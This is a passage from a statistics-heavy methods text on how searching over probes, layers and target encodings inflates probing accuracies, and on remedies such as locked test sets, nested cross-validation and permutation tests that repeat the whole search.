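| 40 | 4 | 37.5% | 43% | 50% |
| 40 | 8 | 22.5% | 27% | 32.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 100 | 4 | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| 100 | 8 | 18% | 21% | 24% |

In every row, the average best accuracy among 100 useless probes is above the threshold for one probe. Applying a one-probe threshold such as 62.5% to the best of 100 useless probes will therefore give a "significant" result nearly every time. The last column uses the same binomial distribution but limits each probe's false-positive risk to 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.0005. Correlated probes need a somewhat lower threshold, depending on the effective number of comparisons.

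The requirement to exceed the threshold makes a difference with so few examples. Getting 25 of 40 right is exactly 62.5% and has a p-value of 0.077, while 26 right has a p-value of 0.040. (For 40 examples and p below 0.001, the paper's text gives 70% in one place and its table gives 75%. The binomial distribution agrees with the table.)

Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008), in *Better than random?*, had earlier obtained similar limits by simulation, but they list them by the number of trials per class. Their entry for 40 trials therefore refers to 80 trials in total with two classes and 320 with eight, so it can't be compared directly with the table above. They also re-examined papers from their own group. In one, with four classes and 72 trials per class, one of the eight participants had scored 32.6% with one method, just above the 31.6% that guessing could reach at the 1% level.

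Combrisson and Jerbi also ran three kinds of classifier on 100 sets of random noise. With small samples, some sets gave accuracies as high as 70% for two classes and 50% for four. They attribute this to small samples being a poor approximation of true randomness. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* disputes that explanation. In its simulations, validation methods that kept training and test data strictly apart gave chance accuracy at every sample size, and only methods that pooled the two were too optimistic. The papers disagree partly because the first reports extreme scores and the second reports averages. A small sample spreads out a useless classifier's scores without raising their average, and the exact formula also gives about 70% for the best of 100 scores on 40 examples.

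### Unequal classes

The rescaled score assumes equally common classes. A researcher can balance the classes for one encoding by choosing the test examples, but seldom for every encoding in a search. In Othello, squares are empty 47% of the time on average, so a probe for "is the square empty?" that always answers no is right 53% of the time. A probe for "is the square mine?" that always answers no is right about 73% of the time, because only about half of the discs belong to the player to move. An ownership probe with 73% accuracy may therefore have learned nothing, but a search that ranks encodings by raw accuracy would pick it over an emptiness probe with 70% accuracy, which has learned something.

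One remedy is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies calculated separately for each class. With K classes, a probe that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one class and 0% on the others, so its balanced accuracy is 1/K regardless of the class proportions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses balanced accuracy for its two-class probes, with 50% as chance.

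Classifiers with similar raw accuracy can differ in balanced accuracy when one class is larger than the other. *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* compares two classifiers on breast cancer data over 100 random splits. Their average accuracies were 72.7% and 73.8%. The first classifier found every example of the larger class and none of the smaller, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The second found 92.9% of the larger class and 25.5% of the smaller, for a balanced accuracy of 59%.

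Balanced accuracy gives every encoding the same chance level, but not the same spread around it. If the test set has *n*₁ examples of one class and *n*₀ of the other, and an uninformative probe answers yes and no equally often, the standard deviation of its balanced accuracy is

¼ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

If a probe guesses each class half the time, its balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on a test set with 50 examples of each class. With 10 examples of one class and 90 of the other, the standard deviation is 8.3 points, the same as for a balanced test set of only 36 examples. The best of 100 such probes would reach a balanced accuracy of about 71% on average with the 10:90 split, against 62% with the even one. A search over encodings with different class proportions will therefore tend to pick one with a rare class, because chance produces the highest scores there.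 A probe that leans heavily towards the common class varies less, so the effect depends on how the researcher trains it. To compare encodings fairly, a researcher has to judge each score against the spread of chance scores for the same encoding.

The AUROC also has a chance level of 0.5 for any class proportions, and selecting the best result inflates it just as much. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions, then retrained them with the correctness labels shuffled. The shuffled-label AUROC averaged 0.488 across all layers, four models and four writing styles, but the best-layer values averaged 0.56, and one reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the main finding holds. But if the real score had been 0.60, comparing it with 0.5 would have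 led to the wrong conclusion, because shuffled labels alone reached 0.622.

### Why cross-validated scores vary more

Teams with few labelled examples often can't spare a separate test set and use cross-validation instead. The binomial formula with *N* set to the total number of examples doesn't strictly apply in this case, because it requires the *N* predictions to be independent, and cross-validation predictions are not. In five-fold cross-validation, any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training examples, and each test example also helps to train the other four probes.

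*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracy with true accuracy on brain-imaging data. The cross-validated accuracy was at least 10 points too high in 5% of cases and at least 10 points too low in another 5%. Simulated data with 100 examples gave errors of about the same size, while the binomial distribution predicts 7 points. An error 10/7 as large corresponds to about half as many independent examples, so the expected excess accuracy from searching over many targets grows by the same factor of 1.4. The usual shortcut of calculating a standard error from the spread of the folds gave error bars in the simulations that were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

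Varoquaux then ran an experiment similar to a probing search, using brain scans of one person looking at faces and places. Varoquaux swapped the two labels in every other session so that no classifier should do better than 50%. Nearly 50 standard variants of the analysis, differing in the classifier, the number of selected features and the amount of smoothing, gave accuracies from 44% to 52% on all 12 sessions. With six sessions the highest accuracy was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher who had tried these variants on four sessions could have reported 71% without doing anything unusual.

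Changing the cross-validation scheme doesn't help much. In Combrisson and Jerbi's simulations, five and ten folds gave practically the same spread, and leaving out one example at a time gave a larger one. Repeating the procedure up to 20 times with new random splits barely reduced the spread, since repetition averages out the variation due to how the sample is split but not the variation due to which examples are in it.

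Studies differ on how badly the binomial thresholds fail. Combrisson and Jerbi found them close to thresholds from 10,000 random relabellings of their noise data, though slightly too lenient for small samples. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and Gomez (2014) were more critical in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, and Combrisson and Jerbi accept that the deviation can be significant below 100 examples. For a cross-validated probe, the thresholds in the table above are best read as lower limits.

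### Scores below chance

Cross-validated scores can also fall well below chance, even though a useless probe might be expected to get about half the answers right. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, traced this to a dependence between the training and test parts of a small sample. Each class has a fixed average over the whole sample, so if its held-out examples happen to average above that value, its remaining examples must average below it.

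Suppose two classes have the same average activation in the full sample, and a fraction *f* of the examples is held out. The difference between the class averages in the training part then equals −f/(1 − f) times the difference in the test part. The two differences have opposite signs, so a classifier that follows the training averages gets the direction of the test difference wrong. In a blog post about the paper, Etzel (2016) drew a toy dataset with 12 examples in each of two nearly identical classes. In one of the three folds, the classifier got only one of the eight held-out examples right.

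The resulting distribution of scores is lopsided, with a few scores far below chance and the most common score slightly above it. Jamalabadi and colleagues point out that this produces too many scores above chance when the sample and the effect are both small. They recommend p-values from randomisation tests instead of from formulas that assume a symmetric distribution.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that the labels alone can bias results when one example is held out at a time. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, holding out a positive one leaves 49 positives among the 99 training examples, and holding out a negative one leaves 50. A model that finds no signal in its inputs predicts the proportion of positives in its training set, so it scores held-out positives slightly lower than held-out negatives. On random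 data, where the AUROC should average 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest neighbours, which depend less on the overall proportion, averaged 0.48. The bias also favours weaker regularisation, so it can distort a search for the best penalty. Austin and colleagues removed the bias by giving every training set the same proportion of positives. They either made the held-out groups exactly balanced or, for each held-out example, dropped one random training example of the opposite class.

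A balanced design can also give misleading results. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the measurement depends only on the order, with 10 for the first trial and 20 for the second. Over all four runs A and B both average 15, and a standard test finds no difference. If the researcher holds out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 in the training runs and B averages 13.3. The classifier then labels the held-out 10 as B and the held-out 20 as A, both wrong. The same happens when any other run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

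Probing datasets often contain small, balanced groups of related examples. Suppose ten statements mention Peru, five true and five false, and a random split puts four true and three false ones into training. Only one of the three left for testing is then true, so a probe that has learned to associate Peru with truth will score below chance on them. A score of 30% on a small dataset therefore isn't evidence that the network encodes the variable "in reverse". If a researcher flips the probe's predictions and reports 70%, the flip is one more choice in the search. Görgen and colleagues advise running the whole analysis on simulated data with no effect, and on each design variable alone, such as trial order, because an ordinary test of the same variable would miss the problem.

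### A perfect fit to the training data

Small samples have a further effect on the training side, where a linear probe can fit any labels at all once it has enough dimensions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2ⁿ ways of labelling *n* points as yes or no a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let L(n, d) be the number of separable labellings in *d* dimensions for boundaries through the origin, and add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so L(n, d − 1) labellings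 extend to two. Hence

L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1)

and working this back to a single point gives

L(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to d − 1

When *n* is no larger than *d*, the sum includes every term and L(n, d) is 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. When *n* is 2*d*, exactly half of them are. The theorem requires every set of *d* or fewer points to be linearly independent, which normally holds for activations if no example appears twice.

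A probe on a list of 512 activations has 513 adjustable numbers per boundary, counting the constant. With up to 513 training examples, it can fit any two-class labelling perfectly, including a random one. With 1,000 examples, it can still fit 79% of all labellings. That share falls to 50% at 1,026 examples, 1.3% at 1,100, and below one in a million at 1,200. Every encoding in a search is therefore guaranteed to reach 100% training accuracy on 400 examples, so that accuracy can't help to choose between them. Cover (1965), *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, gives the general rule as a capacity of two examples per adjustable number.

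Cover also studied whether a perfect fit to random labels determines the label of a new point. For 1,024 randomly labelled examples in 512 dimensions, the 1964 formulas imply that about 95% of new points are ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit all the training data put the point on the yes side and others put it on the no side. The training procedure determines which of these boundaries the probe uses.

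Probes on large language models are often in this range. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR* that there are often about as many activations per token as labelled examples, or more, and that the classes are often almost perfectly separable in training. When the separation is perfect, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights has no finite solution, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always reduces the training loss. The choice of penalty also matters more here than in the earlier check on tabular models. Over six models and six datasets, choosing the penalty on validation data gave test accuracy 3.5 points higher than using a fixed penalty, averaged across layers.

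*Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on 2,625 examples with 5,376 activations each, so the probe could have fitted any two-class labelling of them, and the paper lists overfitting among its limitations. Small training sets can also make probe scores too low. The score on one control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then to 852. With only the smallest training set, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the activations did not contain the variable.

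## Choosing on one part of the data and scoring on another

Selection inflation disappears if the invented team chooses a probe on one part of its data and scores it on another. A probe that did well by chance has no advantage over the others on positions that weren't used to make the choice.

### A locked test set

The simplest arrangement is to divide the labelled examples into three parts before any training. The team fits all 720 probes on the training part, scores them on the selection part and keeps the best one. It then scores that probe once on the test part and reports the result, whatever it is. The test part is locked, meaning that nothing in it may influence an earlier step. Even the averages used to rescale the activations have to come from the training examples, and all positions from the same game should go in the same part.

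The team selects the target encoding just as it selects the layer and the penalty, so it compares all six encodings on the selection part and needs only the winner's labels for the test part. It still has to judge encodings with different class proportions against their own chance scores. Otherwise it could choose a poor encoding, and the locked test would give an unbiased score for that encoding without correcting the choice.

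The team in the invented study already used the 200 positions for selection, so it needs new ones, such as five from each of 40 new games. A p-value below 0.05 requires only 113 correct answers (56.5%) on the new positions, compared with 128 on the old ones.

The locked score estimates the accuracy of one fixed probe, with its encoding, layer and weights, on fresh examples of the same kind. With 200 test positions, the score's margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

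Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for both selection and testing. Suppose the team cannot get new games, and one of its 720 probes has a true accuracy of 60% while the other 719 have learned nothing. If the scores are independent and the team selects on all 200 positions, the good probe gets the highest score a little over a third of the time. If the team keeps 100 positions for testing and selects on the other 100, the chance falls to roughly one in eight. The test score would be unbiased, but it would usually belong to a useless probe, and the team might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't encode the variable. With so little data, a permutation test that repeats the whole search may be the better choice, since it needs no separate test set.

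### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every example for both selection and scoring, but never in the same round. Suppose the team has 1,000 labelled positions from 200 games and divides the games into five outer folds. It sets one fold aside and uses ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the other four to run the whole search over all six encodings, 24 layers and five penalties. It then refits the configuration with the best inner score on all four folds and scores it on the held-out fold. After doing this for each outer fold, the team averages the five scores.

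| With 1,000 positions | Locked test set, split 60:20:20 | Nested cross-validation, five outer and five inner folds |
|---|---|---|
| Positions for fitting each probe in the search | 600 | 640 |
| Positions for choosing | 200 | 800 in each round |
| Positions for the final score | 200 | 1,000 over all rounds |
| Probes trained | 720 | 18,005 |
| What the score describes | one fixed probe | the result of running the search |

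The outer folds can also serve as the inner ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses five folds. To score one fold, it tries eight penalties on the other four, training on three and computing the AUROC on the fourth in rotation. It then refits the probe on all four with the best penalty. This takes four inner fits per configuration instead of five.

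Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, spell out what the final score estimates. Let k\*(S) be the configuration that a search selects on a sample S, and let ε(k\*(S) ‖ S) be its true error after fitting on that sample. Nested cross-validation estimates the mean of this error over all samples of the same size:

Err = E[ε(k\*(S) ‖ S)]

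The average score therefore measures the procedure of running this search on this much data and keeping the winner. The five rounds may select five different configurations, and the average may not equal the accuracy of any of them.

Different rounds can pick different options, which matters most for the target encoding. If three rounds pick "the player to move has more discs" and two pick "the player to move has more legal moves", the average mixes accuracies for two different variables. It is evidence that the search finds some decodable definition of "ahead", but it is not the accuracy for either variable. The team should report how often each encoding won, and it needs fresh positions to score either one.

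Bernau and colleagues also list the drawbacks. Each round fits its probe on less than the full sample, so the procedure slightly overestimates the error. The inner loop multiplies the computing time, although linear probes train quickly enough that this seldom makes the procedure impractical. Redrawing the inner folds can also change the result noticeably, and the result sometimes falls outside the range of the scores of the configurations tried.

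As an alternative, Bernau and colleagues propose a weighted average that needs no inner loop:

Err ≈ Σ P(k\* = k) × (error of configuration k)

The sum runs over all configurations, and each weight is the estimated probability that the configuration is best. If one configuration would nearly always be best, the estimate is close to that configuration's own score. If many are about equally good, the weights spread out and the estimate moves towards their average. The formula assumes that a configuration's true error on a given sample is unrelated to whether the search selects it there. On four cancer datasets, the formula did about as well as nested cross-validation.

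### Measured gaps in probing studies

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) give the most direct measurement for language models in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for properties such as a word's last letter, using 11 tasks with about 800 examples each. They trained probes at 12 layers, with three folds that never shared a word. For each test fold, they chose the layer that did best on the other two folds. The usual method, reporting the best layer over all folds, gave accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

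A gap of this size is plausible. If 12 layers all had a true accuracy of 80% and independent scores on 800 examples, the highest score would exceed 80% by about 2.3 percentage points on average. Similar layers have correlated scores, which makes the gap smaller. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is not fully nested, because they chose the layer for each test fold using scores from probes trained partly on that fold.

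They also switched to probing 12 layers in every model, which makes the search the same size for each. Their preliminary runs had probed every fourth layer, so deeper models had more layers to choose from. Larger models tend to be deeper, so their bigger search could have produced part of an apparent growth in probe scores with model size.

The gap can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed models of brain recordings in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and initialisation. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer only because it was chosen on the test data. One model's intermediate layer scored 0.006 above the output layer when chosen on test data, but 0.139 below it when chosen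 on validation data. In 11 combinations, an intermediate layer still beat the output layer when chosen on validation data.

Choosing a layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another may work better for language models because their layers score so similarly near the peak. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scored probes by a partial correlation and found that each model's three best candidate layers were within 0.015 of one another. The chosen layers scored lower on a separate test split than on the validation split in 9 of 12 models. The average absolute difference was 4.3% of the score, and the largest was a drop from 0.275 to 0.236, which the paper attributes to testing with three random seeds instead of seven.

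*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares nested with ordinary cross-validation and reports no optimistic bias, but the comparison is a weak test. Nested cross-validation, which searched over ten sizes for a compressed version of the activations, gave an AUROC of 0.905 for one model and 0.788 for the other. Ordinary cross-validation gave 0.910 and 0.761, but it used one fixed size, so the comparison doesn't measure how much picking the best of the ten would have inflated the score.

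Some papers still select on the test data and disclose it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, probed eight models to detect whether an AI agent had just read a text containing hidden malicious instructions. For each model, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out split. These AUROCs range from 0.934 to 0.979, too far above 0.5 for layer selection to explain. But later experiments in the paper use the same layers as defaults, so any score from the same split at those layers includes any inflation from that selection.

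All these gaps come from choosing layers or probe settings for a fixed target. Scores for different encodings can be much less correlated, so a gap of 0.02 from choosing a layer doesn't show how much a search over encodings would inflate the score.

### When the selected layer means little

Nested selection also shows how stable a choice is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 444 programming tasks. The probe used activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. Di Cicco chose among layers 29 to 36 and five penalties by five-fold cross-validation within each of 50 random training sets. The average AUROC on the outer test sets was 0.881.

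The search picked layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and one of five other layers in the remaining 13. In a separate sweep, the cross-validated AUROC of these eight layers ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, so the choice of layer depended largely on the split. The result supports a claim about this range of layers as a whole, but not about layer 30 in particular.

Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008 for the AUROC. This is the uncertainty from averaging over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new sample of tasks, a standard formula based on the 178 passes and 266 failures gives about ±0.035.

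The choice of layer is even more arbitrary when scores are close to the maximum. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 both reached 1.000. Their rule was to take the earliest layer with the best score, so they chose layer 12.

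This kind of rule can choose a poor layer when the final evaluation uses different data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared probes meant to detect false statements by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They chose each probe's layer on held-out examples from its training data, again taking the earliest layer with the best AUROC. This gave layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes. The layer 4 probe had AUROCs of 0.645, 0.472, 0.493, 0.551 and 0.520 on five evaluations. The layer 5 probe also did badly, scoring between 0.292 and 0.505.

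von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose the layers for those two probes on a separate set of role-play examples, which gave layers 22 and 36, and they report the results for both choices. The early layers had won fairly on examples like those in training. Separating selection from scoring removes the inflation on fresh examples of the same kind, but it offers no protection when the new examples are of a different kind.

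### Redefining the target after seeing the test score

A test set is no longer held-out data once someone uses its score to decide what to try next. Suppose the team's probe for "black has more discs" fails on the test set. The team redefines "ahead" as "the player to move has more discs", trains again and gets a good score on the same test set. The new definition may be sensible, but the test positions have become selection data, because the team tried this definition in response to the first test score and would probably have tried another if it had failed too. If a team keeps redefining an uninformative target until it gets a p-value below 0.05, and the attempts are independent, it has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

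*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses random data to show that a holdout score is inflated when the holdout set also helped choose the variables. The simulation had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes/no label. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. The analyst then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 remaining variables with the strongest training correlations. These predictions were right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

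A random correlation that passes the one-standard-deviation filter averages about 1.5 standard deviations, which is 0.015 with 10,000 examples. Summed over 500 variables, this shifts the vote towards the right answer by an average of 7.6 units on the holdout examples and zero on fresh data. The vote's standard deviation is √500, or 22.4, so it is right on about 63% of the holdout examples.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout set, which the researcher can query only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, such as a probe's accuracy, the program compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average, so the researcher learns only that the probe did not overfit. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed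 number of times before it stops answering queries.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted answers grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points to this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a version that answers only yes or no.

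The theorem's constants are a bigger obstacle for a probing study. For 720 questions, a tolerance of five points, a 5% risk of failure and a budget of one overfitted probe, the theorem requires about 6.7 million holdout examples. The method worked with 10,000 in the random-data experiment, but Dwork and colleagues say they used smaller parameters there than the proof needs.

Linear probes can fit any labels on a small training set, so every uninformative encoding would use up some of the budget. The proof still holds with any other estimate in place of the training average, and cross-validated accuracy on the training data would be a sensible substitute.

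The same paper contains a simpler rule. If everything a researcher has learned from the test set fits into *k* bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next analyses. The next analysis is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely to give a false positive as one fixed in advance. Five pass-or-fail verdicts are five bits, so after seeing them the researcher should multiply the next p-value by 32. If the researcher sees the actual accuracies instead, the correction becomes too large to be useful. An accuracy on 200 positions can take 201 values, so five of them allow about 3 × 10¹¹ combinations.

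These procedures are unnecessary when new examples are easy to produce. A team studying a board game can generate new games to test each revised encoding, but a team with 80 handwritten sentences has to limit how often it uses its test set.

### The argument for always taking the best probe

Picking the top score might seem to have a theoretical justification. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and the activations R:

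I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe assigns a probability to each possible label. Its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. This equals H(T | R) plus a term for how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and that term is never negative. Therefore

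I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and the best probe gives the tightest one, so on this view a probe cannot be too good. Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry that a powerful probe might "learn the task" instead of revealing what the activations contain, because they see no difference between the two. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the distinction is also valid in information-theoretic terms.

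The lower bound holds for a probe's true cross-entropy, averaged over all possible examples, but researchers estimate cross-entropy on a finite sample. Pimentel and colleagues note that the estimate becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. With a finite sample, each estimated bound can be above or below its true value, and a search that takes the highest of many favours those that came out too high. The highest estimate is therefore no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

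In the invented study, suppose the activations carry no information about which side is ahead, and the winning probe always gives its answer a probability of 0.6. The labels are balanced, so H(T) is one bit. With 62% of the answers right, the measured cross-entropy is 0.96 bits, which suggests that the activations contain at least 0.04 bits of information when they contain none. On fresh positions, where the probe is right half the time, its cross-entropy is 1.03 bits and the bound is −0.03 bits, which is correct but uninformative.

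Pimentel and colleagues avoid the problem in their own experiments. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and reported its cross-entropy on test data. Their advice to take the best probe is therefore compatible with a locked test set, as long as the probe is chosen using validation data.

The argument also concerns the choice of a probe for one fixed property. A search over encodings changes T, and therefore the quantity that the probe bounds. Pimentel and colleagues prove that a network's activations contain exactly as much information about a property as the input does, provided that different inputs produce different activations. In Othello the moves determine the board, so under the same condition the activations fully determine each disc's colour and whether it is "mine" or "yours". The gap between 75.0% and 99.6% for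 the two sets of labels measures how easily a linear probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and leave its definition to future work.

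## Permutation tests that repeat the whole search

A locked test set needs examples that weren't used in the choice, and a team with only 200 scored positions may not have enough to set any aside. It can instead keep all its data and measure how well the same search does when there is nothing to find. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a study of diet. In 2008 researchers who had tested many foods reported that women who ate more breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to conceive boys, with a p-value of 0.0034. Critics shuffled the sexes of the fetuses among the mothers and tested all the foods again. They concluded that a p-value as small as 0.0034 would occur about 28% of the time if food had no effect, so the p-value for the cereal claim, adjusted for the search, is about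 0.28.

A search-wide permutation test for probes repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the entire search after each shuffle, and compares the best score on the real labels with the best scores on the shuffled labels.

### The algorithm

The team first writes its search as a single function. The function takes the activations at all 24 layers for every position, along with each position's raw state (the board and the player to move). It builds the six target encodings from the raw states, trains the 720 probes on the training positions, scores them on the 200 held-out positions, and returns the highest accuracy.

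1. Run the function on the real data and store the result, 62%.
2. Shuffle the raw states among the positions, so that each set of activations is paired with the board from some other position. Use the same shuffle for all layers, and shuffle the training and held-out positions separately.
3. Rebuild all six encodings from the shuffled states.
4. Refit all 720 probes, score them, and store the highest accuracy, whichever probe it belongs to.
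5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new shuffle each time, B times in all.
6. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled bests at or above the real best) / (B + 1).

Suppose the team runs 999 shuffles and 61 of them produce a best accuracy of 62% or more (invented counts, like the rest of the example). Then p is (61 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.062. The same score had a p-value of 0.0004 for a single probe fixed in advance, and a probability of 0.26 as the best of 720 independent probes. About 150 independent probes would also give 0.062, but the team didn't have to guess how strongly its layers and penalties overlap to get this figure.

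The shuffling has to start from the raw states because all six encodings are computed from the same boards and depend on one another. Shuffling each encoding's labels separately would remove that dependence and give the shuffled search more independent attempts than the real one. Shuffling separately for each layer would likewise remove the similarity between neighbouring layers. Either mistake usually makes the shuffled bests too high and the test too strict. A single shuffle of the raw states, used for every encoding and layer, breaks only the link between activations and states. Step 2 also assumes that any position can swap states with any other, which isn't true of five positions from the same game, so the choice of shuffling unit needs separate treatment.

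The p-value of 0.062 is noisy because the shuffles are random. With 999 shuffles, its standard error is about 0.008, so a second run could land below 0.05. The team should fix B and the random seed in advance, since drawing new shuffles until the p-value looks better is another search.

A low p-value would show that the activations carry information about the board under at least one of the encodings, but not which ones, and the 62% would still be inflated. An accuracy estimate without that inflation requires fresh positions or nested cross-validation. The team can put nested cross-validation inside the function, so that every shuffle returns the nested cross-validation score instead of the highest score. The best scores from the shuffled runs also give a baseline, and Boulesteix and Strobl proposed reporting the median of those scores beside the best score on the real data.

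### Counting the real search among the shuffles

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real search. If the activations and the states are unrelated, the real pairing is one more random pairing, so its best score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 best scores. The probability that it ranks in the top *k* is *k*/(B + 1). If 61 shuffled searches have best scores at or above the real one, the real one ranks 62nd out of 1,000.

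Many researchers leave out the 1 and divide the count *b* by the number of shuffles *m*. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated what that does to the error rate. Under the null hypothesis, *b* takes each value from 0 to *m* with the same probability, 1/(m + 1). A test that rejects whenever b/m is at most α therefore gives a false positive with probability

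(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ is *mα* rounded down. For α = 0.05 this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.9% with 100. The excess is small for a single test with many shuffles, but it matters a lot when researchers combine many tests. Phipson and Smyth take the case of 30,000 genes, none of which differs between two groups, with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests removes them, since zero times 30,000 is still zero.

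The corrected formula can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1) for B shuffles. The smallest p-value is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.001 with 999, and claiming p < 0.0001 requires at least 10,000. The formula is slightly too cautious if the same arrangement can come up twice, but the effect is noticeable only when few distinct arrangements exist, for example when a dataset has a handful of exchangeable groups.

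Ties need care in a probing study because accuracy on 200 positions moves in steps of half a point, so many shuffled bests will equal the real one. Among 720 independent, uninformative probes, the best gets at least 124 positions right with probability 0.26 and at least 125 with probability 0.16. If the real best is 124, a program that counts only shuffled bests strictly above it would report a p-value of 0.16 instead of 0.26.

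Adding 1 makes the p-value too high as an estimate, especially for small p-values and few shuffles. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013), a blog post on the statistics of brain imaging, records an objection from the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso. If the null hypothesis is false, the real score comes from a different distribution than the shuffled ones, so it should not be counted with them. That is correct, but a p-value's guarantee applies only when the null hypothesis is true, and then the real score does come from the same distribution and should be counted.

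### The largest score and the smallest p-value

Statisticians call this the max-statistic method. Westfall and Young described it for multiple testing in a 1993 book. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) explained it to brain-imaging researchers, who test for activity separately at very many points in the brain.

For each shuffle, the team must record the highest score in the whole search, not the score of the probe that won on the real data. Suppose the winner used the second encoding at layer 14, and the team shuffled the labels but refitted only that probe. Its score of 62% would get a p-value of about 0.0004, which is too small because the shuffled results leave out the 719 other probes that might have won. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) makes the general point that a list built from anything but the maximum leaves out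 the chance that some other test scored higher.

A single list of maxima works well if all the scores are on the same scale, but badly if the encodings have different chance levels. For example, always answering no is right 53% of the time for Othello's "empty" encoding and 73% of the time for "mine". In a search over both, nearly every shuffled best would come from "mine" and be around 73% or above, so an "empty" probe with 70% accuracy could never be significant.

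The min-p method puts the scores on a common scale first, by turning each into a p-value against its own chance distribution and then taking the smallest. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* gives the two definitions side by side. For a test *i* with score *t*ᵢ and ordinary p-value *p*ᵢ, the corrected p-values are

max-statistic: P(largest of all scores ≥ *t*ᵢ)

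min-p: P(smallest of all p-values ≤ *p*ᵢ)

with both probabilities calculated as if every null hypothesis were true.

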